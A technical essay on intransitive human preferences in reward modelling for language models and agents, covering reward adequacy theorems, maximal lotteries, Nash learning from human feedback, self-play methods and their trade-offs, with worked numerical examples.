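Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply this to reward models for language models. They call a reward adequate if, for any two responses, it gives the higher number to the one the majority prefers. The reward doesn't have to match the percentage of people who prefer it. If no pair is tied, an adequate reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle (Theorem 2.1). This is the earlier result about finite rankings, applied to majorities.

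For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of possible groups have cyclic preferences. They drew the shares of people holding each of the six rankings at random, with every combination equally likely, which gives an exact value of 1/16. The 6% therefore comes from how the simulation was set up and doesn't measure human preferences.

### Do cycles become almost certain with many responses?

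Liu and colleagues also prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Theorem 2.2 covers labellers who choose their rankings completely at random. Theorem 2.3 extends this to the Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher. Each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeller draws the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked.

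The reason is simple for three labellers. Divide the responses into separate groups of three. In both models, what happens in one group is independent of what happens in the others, and each group forms a cycle with probability

$$\frac{12\,\lambda_1^2\lambda_2^2\lambda_3^2}{(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3)^3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\lambda_3)(\lambda_1+\lambda_3)}.$$

Equal weights give each group a 1/18 probability of forming a cycle, the 5.6% above. With 300 responses there are 100 groups, so the chance of avoiding a cycle is at most $(17/18)^{100}$, or 0.3%. Unequal weights make cycles rarer. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, the probability for one group falls to 0.8%. But Theorem 2.3 requires all weights to lie between two fixed positive limits, which keeps the probability for each group above some minimum, so enough groups will produce a cycle.

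Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences, and that language models trained with them will therefore fail to represent those preferences. Their own model does not support this. Consider two responses $i$ and $j$ in the Luce model. Drawing other responses first doesn't affect which of the two comes out earlier, so a random member of the population prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

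$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards $\ln \lambda_i$. The population's preferences have no cycles, and a reward function reproduces all of them, including the percentages. The cycles appear only in the majority votes of a finite panel, which can differ from the population's by chance.

Larger panels make such differences rarer for any fixed set of responses with different weights. In the example with weights of 9, 3 and 1, the population prefers each response to the next by 75% to 25%, so the majority of a 101-person panel would almost never prefer the worse response. In the theorem, however, the panel size stays fixed while the number of responses grows. Since the weights must stay within the same limits, many responses become almost equally good. With 1,000 responses whose rewards are evenly spaced and whose weights range from 1 to 9,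 the population prefers each response to its neighbour by only 50.05%. No realistic panel could reliably identify the better of two neighbours, but choosing the worse one would barely reduce the reward.

A cycle in the votes of three or five labellers is weak evidence against using a reward model. Developers should keep the individual votes instead of replacing them with the majority answer, because the vote shares indicate which preferences are close. If the Luce model is right, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough individual votes recovers the population's ranking.

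The Luce model may not be right. If a population is split equally between the three rankings in Condorcet's example, its majority preferences form a cycle however many people vote, and no reward can be adequate for them. The political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found a cycle in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister, but noted in 2001 that very few examples from large electorates were known.

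### What preference datasets can reveal

Many datasets for training language models cannot show whether people's preferences form cycles. If annotators compare only one pair of responses per prompt, no cycle can form. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each labeller's answers were transitive by design. Huang and colleagues constructed the cycles in their experiments from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of four responses per prompt on several criteria. Using different criteria for different pairs can create a cycle, but such cycles do not show how often people would form one when judging the responses as a whole.

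Language models used as judges are easier to test, because they can easily compare the same responses many times. Swapping the order of the responses also shows whether a preference depends on which came first. Yi Xu, Laura Ruis and co-authors reported in 2025 that such judges had intransitive preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. As a result, the ranking of the models depended on the choice of baseline. This does not show that human preferences between the same responses are intransitive.

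None of the human experiments in this section measured how often people's comparisons of trajectories from a robot or another agent form cycles, so the rates they found may not apply there. Videos of behaviour can differ in speed, safety and smoothness at once, which might encourage people to switch criteria as Tversky's students did. Large differences in quality, however, would make cycles rarer.

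Comparisons collected in the usual way provide little evidence of how often cycles form. If annotators compare 1,000 random pairs from a pool of 1,000 clips, on average only about 1.3 triples will have all three comparisons. Comparing every pair from a set of 30 clips takes 435 answers and completes 4,060 triples. Annotators would also have to repeat each comparison so that researchers could separate cycles from noise. With 20 answers per pair, 30 clips would require 8,700 answers, while five clips would require 200. Annotators would need to see other clips between repeats, as in the experiments with gambles, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them.

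## What can an agent aim for when preferences form cycles?

In a cycle, each trajectory loses most of its comparisons with some other trajectory, so an agent that always follows the same one is easy to beat. An agent can avoid this by choosing at random, because any finite set of trajectories or policies has a random mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time, even if preferences are not transitive.

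### A mixture that nothing beats

Take the cycle in which trajectory 1 beats 2 with probability 0.6, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.7, and 3 beats 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose the agent draws its trajectory at the start of each episode, with probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. Against a rival that always follows trajectory 1, it wins with probability $0.5w_1 + 0.4w_2 + 0.8w_3$, if a trajectory wins half its comparisons with itself. Setting the win rate against each of the three trajectories to exactly one half gives

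$$-0.1\,w_2 + 0.3\,w_3 = 0, \qquad 0.1\,w_1 - 0.2\,w_3 = 0, \qquad -0.3\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 = 0.$$

So $w_1$ is twice $w_3$, and $w_2$ is three times $w_3$. The probabilities are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

Each trajectory's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Trajectory 2 gets the highest probability because trajectory 3 beats trajectory 1 by the largest margin. Trajectory 3 gets a third of trajectory 2's probability, although a Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores.

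The mixture wins exactly half its comparisons with each trajectory, so it doesn't beat any of them. Its advantage is a better worst case. A rival who knows the agent's strategy can win 80% of the time against trajectory 1, 60% against trajectory 2 and 70% against trajectory 3, but only 50% against the mixture.

The mixture is an equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a trajectory and the one whose trajectory people prefer wins. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric, because both have the same options. If the players can't randomise, choosing second is an advantage, because the first player can guarantee a win rate of only 40%, by choosing trajectory 2. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, this advantage disappears when the players may choose mixtures. Let $V$ be the win rate that the first player can guarantee. The second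 player can then get $1 - V$, and the theorem implies that $V = 1 - V$, so $V = 1/2$. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, gives a two-line version of this argument. It requires only that one side's win is the other's loss, so it doesn't depend on transitivity, which is a condition on three options at a time.

The idea of a randomised winner goes back to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s. In 1984, Peter Fishburn introduced such mixtures to voting theory as maximal lotteries. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), calling the mixture a "von Neumann winner". Linear programming finds it in time polynomial in the number of options.

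Brandt also describes a process that approaches a maximal lottery without solving any equations. Each agent in a large population follows one option. Random pairs of agents are compared, and the loser switches to the winner's option. Occasionally, an agent switches to an option at random. After many rounds, the shares of the population following each option are close to a maximal lottery with high probability.

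### When the mixture is a single option

Liu and colleagues prove that if no pair of options is tied, the game has an equilibrium without randomisation exactly when there is a Condorcet winner (Theorem 3.1). Without ties, an option that nothing beats more than half the time must beat every other option more than half the time, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Conversely, any mixture that gives some probability to other options loses to the Condorcet winner more than half the time, so always choosing the Condorcet winner is the only equilibrium.

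If an added trajectory beats each of the other three 51% of the time, the equilibrium always selects it, even though those three form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model does not rank the added trajectory first.

If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, the mixture includes at least three options. All of them belong to the smallest set whose members each beat every option outside it (Theorem 3.6). The mixture may leave out some members of that set. Liu and colleagues give an example in which four responses form a cycle but only three have positive probability.

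Adding exact copies of an option doesn't change the other options' equilibrium probabilities either, since the copies share the original's probability. Dudík and colleagues consider this important because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically. Copies can, however, change which option has the highest average win rate. In the three-trajectory cycle, trajectories 2 and 3 tie for the highest average. Adding a copy of trajectory 1 puts 3 alone at the top, and adding a copy of 3 instead puts 2 there.

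*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only voting rule that meets two consistency conditions and some mild technical ones. First, if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too. Second, adding variants of one option must leave the probabilities of the others unchanged, and the variants must divide that option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. No deterministic rule can satisfy both conditions.

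### Utilities for pairs

Fishburn had already proposed a utility that allows cycles in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982). It assigns a number $\varphi(\tau, \tau')$ to each pair of trajectories instead of one number to each trajectory. The number is positive if $\tau$ is better, and it changes sign when the two swap places, which makes the utility "skew-symmetric". Lottery $p$ is better than lottery $q$ if the average over independent draws is positive:

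$$\varphi(p, q) = \sum_{\tau, \tau'} p(\tau)\,q(\tau')\,\varphi(\tau, \tau') > 0.$$

If $\varphi(\tau, \tau') = u(\tau) - u(\tau')$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $\varphi$ can only be 1, 0 or −1, it compares policies by counting wins. Other choices of $\varphi$ can express both cycles and strength of preference. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) gives axioms under which a person's choices reveal both such a utility and the probabilities they assign to events.

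The minimax argument works for any skew-symmetric utility, but the mixture depends on how $\varphi$ measures the margins. Using log-odds instead of win rates changes the probabilities in the example to 0.32, 0.53 and 0.15. Counting only which trajectory the majority prefers makes all three equal. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker warn in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* that people who recommend maximal lotteries often overlook this distinction. It matters a little here, because trajectories 2 and 3 would each beat the equal mixture 53% of the time.

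### Finding the mixture among many policies

Dudík and colleagues consider an agent that sees some information, such as a search query, before it acts. They treat each policy as one option in a game. In their first algorithm, two copies of a learning program each choose an action, a person compares the results, and the winning copy gets a reward of 1 and the other −1. If each copy learns to do about as well as the best fixed policy would have done, their average behaviour approaches the game's equilibrium. This algorithm stores a weight for every policy. Two other algorithms search the policies with a standard classification method, so their time and memory grow only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

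Gilbert and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes in 2015. With ten states and four actions there are already about a million deterministic policies that depend only on the state, so writing out the whole game is impractical. However, finding the best reply to a known opponent is an ordinary reward problem. If the opponent produces the lottery $q$, each trajectory earns

$$r(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} q(\tau')\,\varphi(\tau, \tau')$$

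at the end of the episode, and any standard method can maximise the average.

Their "double oracle" algorithm starts with a few policies, solves the small game between them, finds the best reply to the resulting mixture and adds it to the list. In the three-trajectory cycle, if the algorithm starts with trajectory 1, the best reply is 3. Trajectory 3 wins the game between those two, so the algorithm next adds 2, the best reply to 3. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is the mixture above, and the algorithm stops because no reply beats it.

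The double oracle requires the transition probabilities and may have to store many policies. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues replace it with a version of fictitious play, in which the agent repeatedly learns the best reply to the average of its own past behaviour. A single episode can't show whether this has worked, so they measure how far the best reply would beat the outcomes of all episodes so far. They also prove that the algorithm comes as close to an optimal mixture as desired.

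In these algorithms the agent draws a complete policy at the start of an episode, but it can instead randomise along the way. Gilbert and colleagues give an example with three dice that beat one another in a cycle, where the best mixture rolls A, B and C with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. The agent can produce this mixture by first deciding whether to roll A, which it does with probability 3/13, and otherwise choosing B with probability 3/10 or C with probability 7/10. In general, an agent that randomises along the way must remember its earlier actions, as in the button example.

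### Training language models against themselves

Google DeepMind researchers applied the same game to language models in Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of a reward model, they train a network to predict which of two responses people prefer. The language model $\pi$ then plays against an opponent $\pi'$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that people prefer the response from $\pi$. In practice, each player also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. One way to train, which Koriyama and Liang analyse, works in rounds. Each new version starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of responses that do well against the previous version.

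Huang and colleagues list several later methods with the same aim, including Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). In SPPO, the model generates several responses, the preference network estimates how often each would beat the model's other responses, and training makes the responses with high estimated win rates more likely.

Successive versions of the agent can cycle during training. Against an equal mixture of the three trajectories, trajectory 1 wins 43% of the time and trajectories 2 and 3 each win 53%, so training makes 1 rarer. But 3 does well only because it beats 1, so it soon falls behind 2. Once 2 is common, 1 starts winning again, followed by 3. In the basic form of such training, the average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium, but the latest version may stay far from it. A penalty for moving away from the reference model can stop the cycling, but it also shifts the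 equilibrium towards that model.

In 2026, Huang and colleagues introduced a self-play method that changes the game during training. It begins with the part of the preferences that a reward can express and gradually adds the cyclic part. The best version won 44.75% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for answer length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark. This version did better than SPPO with either a Bradley–Terry or a vector-only preference model.

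These results show that self-play can train competitive models, but they are poor evidence of an equilibrium. Both benchmarks compare a model with a fixed baseline. The chance of beating a fixed opponent is a single number for each response, so an agent with an ordinary reward could maximise it. A direct test would train new opponents to beat the finished model.

Liu and colleagues also value the equilibrium because it can preserve minority preferences by giving varied responses. They prove that, for a fixed panel of labellers who rank responses according to the Luce model, a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses $n$ grows. With three labellers, its probability falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. When $n$ is large, the equilibrium is therefore almost certainly a mixture. But like the cycles in the Luce model, this variety comes from the small panel's sampling error.

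The equilibrium doesn't protect minorities in general either. If 51% of people prefer response A to response B, it always gives A. "Random dictatorship", which picks a person at random and follows their first choice, would give B 49% of the time.

### A Markov chain instead of a game

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning prepares for an opponent who chooses responses to beat the model, which may be too pessimistic for a system that is supposed to write good answers. They propose repeated improvement instead. Given a current response $x$, their method draws a new response $y$ with probability proportional to

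$$\mu_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x, y)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of $y$, and $U(x,y)$ measures how strongly people prefer $y$ to $x$. Repeating this gives a Markov chain, a random process in which each draw depends only on the one before. The method's answer to a cycle is the share of time that the chain spends on each response in the long run.

If $U$ is the log-odds of preferring $y$, then $e^U$ is the odds. In the three-trajectory cycle, with a reference model that gives all three equal probability, the chain moves from trajectory 1 to 3 with probability 0.71. The table compares the chain's long-run shares with those of the other methods. The penalty has the same strength in both rows that include it.

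| Method | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to average log-odds, with penalty | 23% | 38% | 39% | 55% |
| Equilibrium on log-odds, with penalty | 25% | 41% | 34% | 54% |
| Markov chain | 27% | 39% | 34% | 54% |
| Equilibrium on win rates, no penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% | 50% |

With this penalty, the equilibrium is barely harder to beat than the policy trained on a single reward. The guarantee that it wins at least half the time holds exactly only when there is no penalty, and developers rarely train without one.

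Koriyama and Liang prove that the chain approaches its long-run shares at a geometric rate, which is faster when a reward function nearly fits the preferences. In this example, each step removes at least 17% of the remaining distance. When the misfit is small, neither the chain nor Nash learning changes much after the second round, so two rounds may be enough if training is expensive.

### The case for keeping one reward

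A reward model takes less computation than a network that processes two responses together. With 16 responses, the reward model scores each one once, while the network has to process all 120 pairs. The vector-based preference models that Huang and colleagues study avoid this problem because they also process each response only once, and comparing the resulting vectors takes little computation.

Optimising a fixed reward is also simpler than self-play. Each round of self-play may be an ordinary reward problem, but the reward changes with the opponent, so developers may need many rounds and may have to keep or average old versions of the agent. This extra work brings little benefit if cycles are rare or involve only responses that nobody would choose.

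Some cycles disappear when developers stop pooling the data. Liu and colleagues assume that every labeller has a strict ranking, so in their model a separate reward for each person would fit perfectly. In Condorcet's example with three labellers, a system that knows who is asking can always give each person their first choice, whereas the equilibrium gives everyone their last choice a third of the time. A reward that depends on the context can also fit the academic whose ranking changes from day to day.

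This requires data about who gave each answer and in what circumstances. It also doesn't solve the problem when everyone has to share one outcome, such as a robot's route through a hospital. Averaging the separate rewards avoids cycles, but someone has to decide how to compare one person's reward scale with another's. Averaging also doesn't help when one person's own choices form cycles, as they did in Tversky's experiment.

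Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it isn't obvious that an agent should choose it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two labellers rank the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst, and three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Nash learning selects $y_3$, which beats each of the others by three votes to two, while a fitted reward selects $y_1$. Liu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the reward, but $y_1$ is everyone's first or second choice, and $y_3$ is last for two of the five labellers. *maximal lottery lotteries exist*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that a maximal lottery can miss a compromise that people would have negotiated, and favours a scheme that also considers which gambles each voter would accept.

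### Mixing in options that people would reject

A mixture can look good on average and still produce a result that most people would want to change. In the three-trajectory cycle, 80% of people prefer trajectory 3 when the agent follows 1, 60% prefer 1 when it follows 2, and 70% prefer 2 when it follows 3. Weighted by the mixture's probabilities, an average of 68% would prefer the trajectory that beats the one they got. Always following trajectory 2 keeps this figure at 60%, the lowest possible. Trajectory 2 is therefore the better choice for limiting complaints afterwards, though the mixture is better against a rival who can prepare for the agent.

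An agent that uses the mixture also has to keep to the trajectory it draws. If it draws trajectory 2 and then consults the same preferences again, it will prefer to switch to trajectory 1.

Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that a lottery would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They think it suits frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch or which song a radio station plays next, because the results even out over time. The probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time, with no randomness. A robot that cleans a building every day could divide its days between three routes this way, but a patient who receives one course of treatment doesn't benefit from the average.

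They add that maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, and then usually over few options. In simulated elections with up to 30 options, the lottery gave positive probability to fewer than four on average. The number is this small because voters' preferences are structured. Brandt notes that when the comparison results are random, the lottery includes half the options on average.

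A mixture of only a few options can still include a dangerous one. Suppose A, B and C are replies to a medical question, and two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The equilibrium gives each reply a third of the time. If C would seriously harm a few patients, the comparisons don't reveal it, because a vote against a harmful reply counts the same as a vote against a clumsy one. A designer can remove unacceptable replies before computing the mixture, but has to ask people which replies are unacceptable as well as which they prefer.
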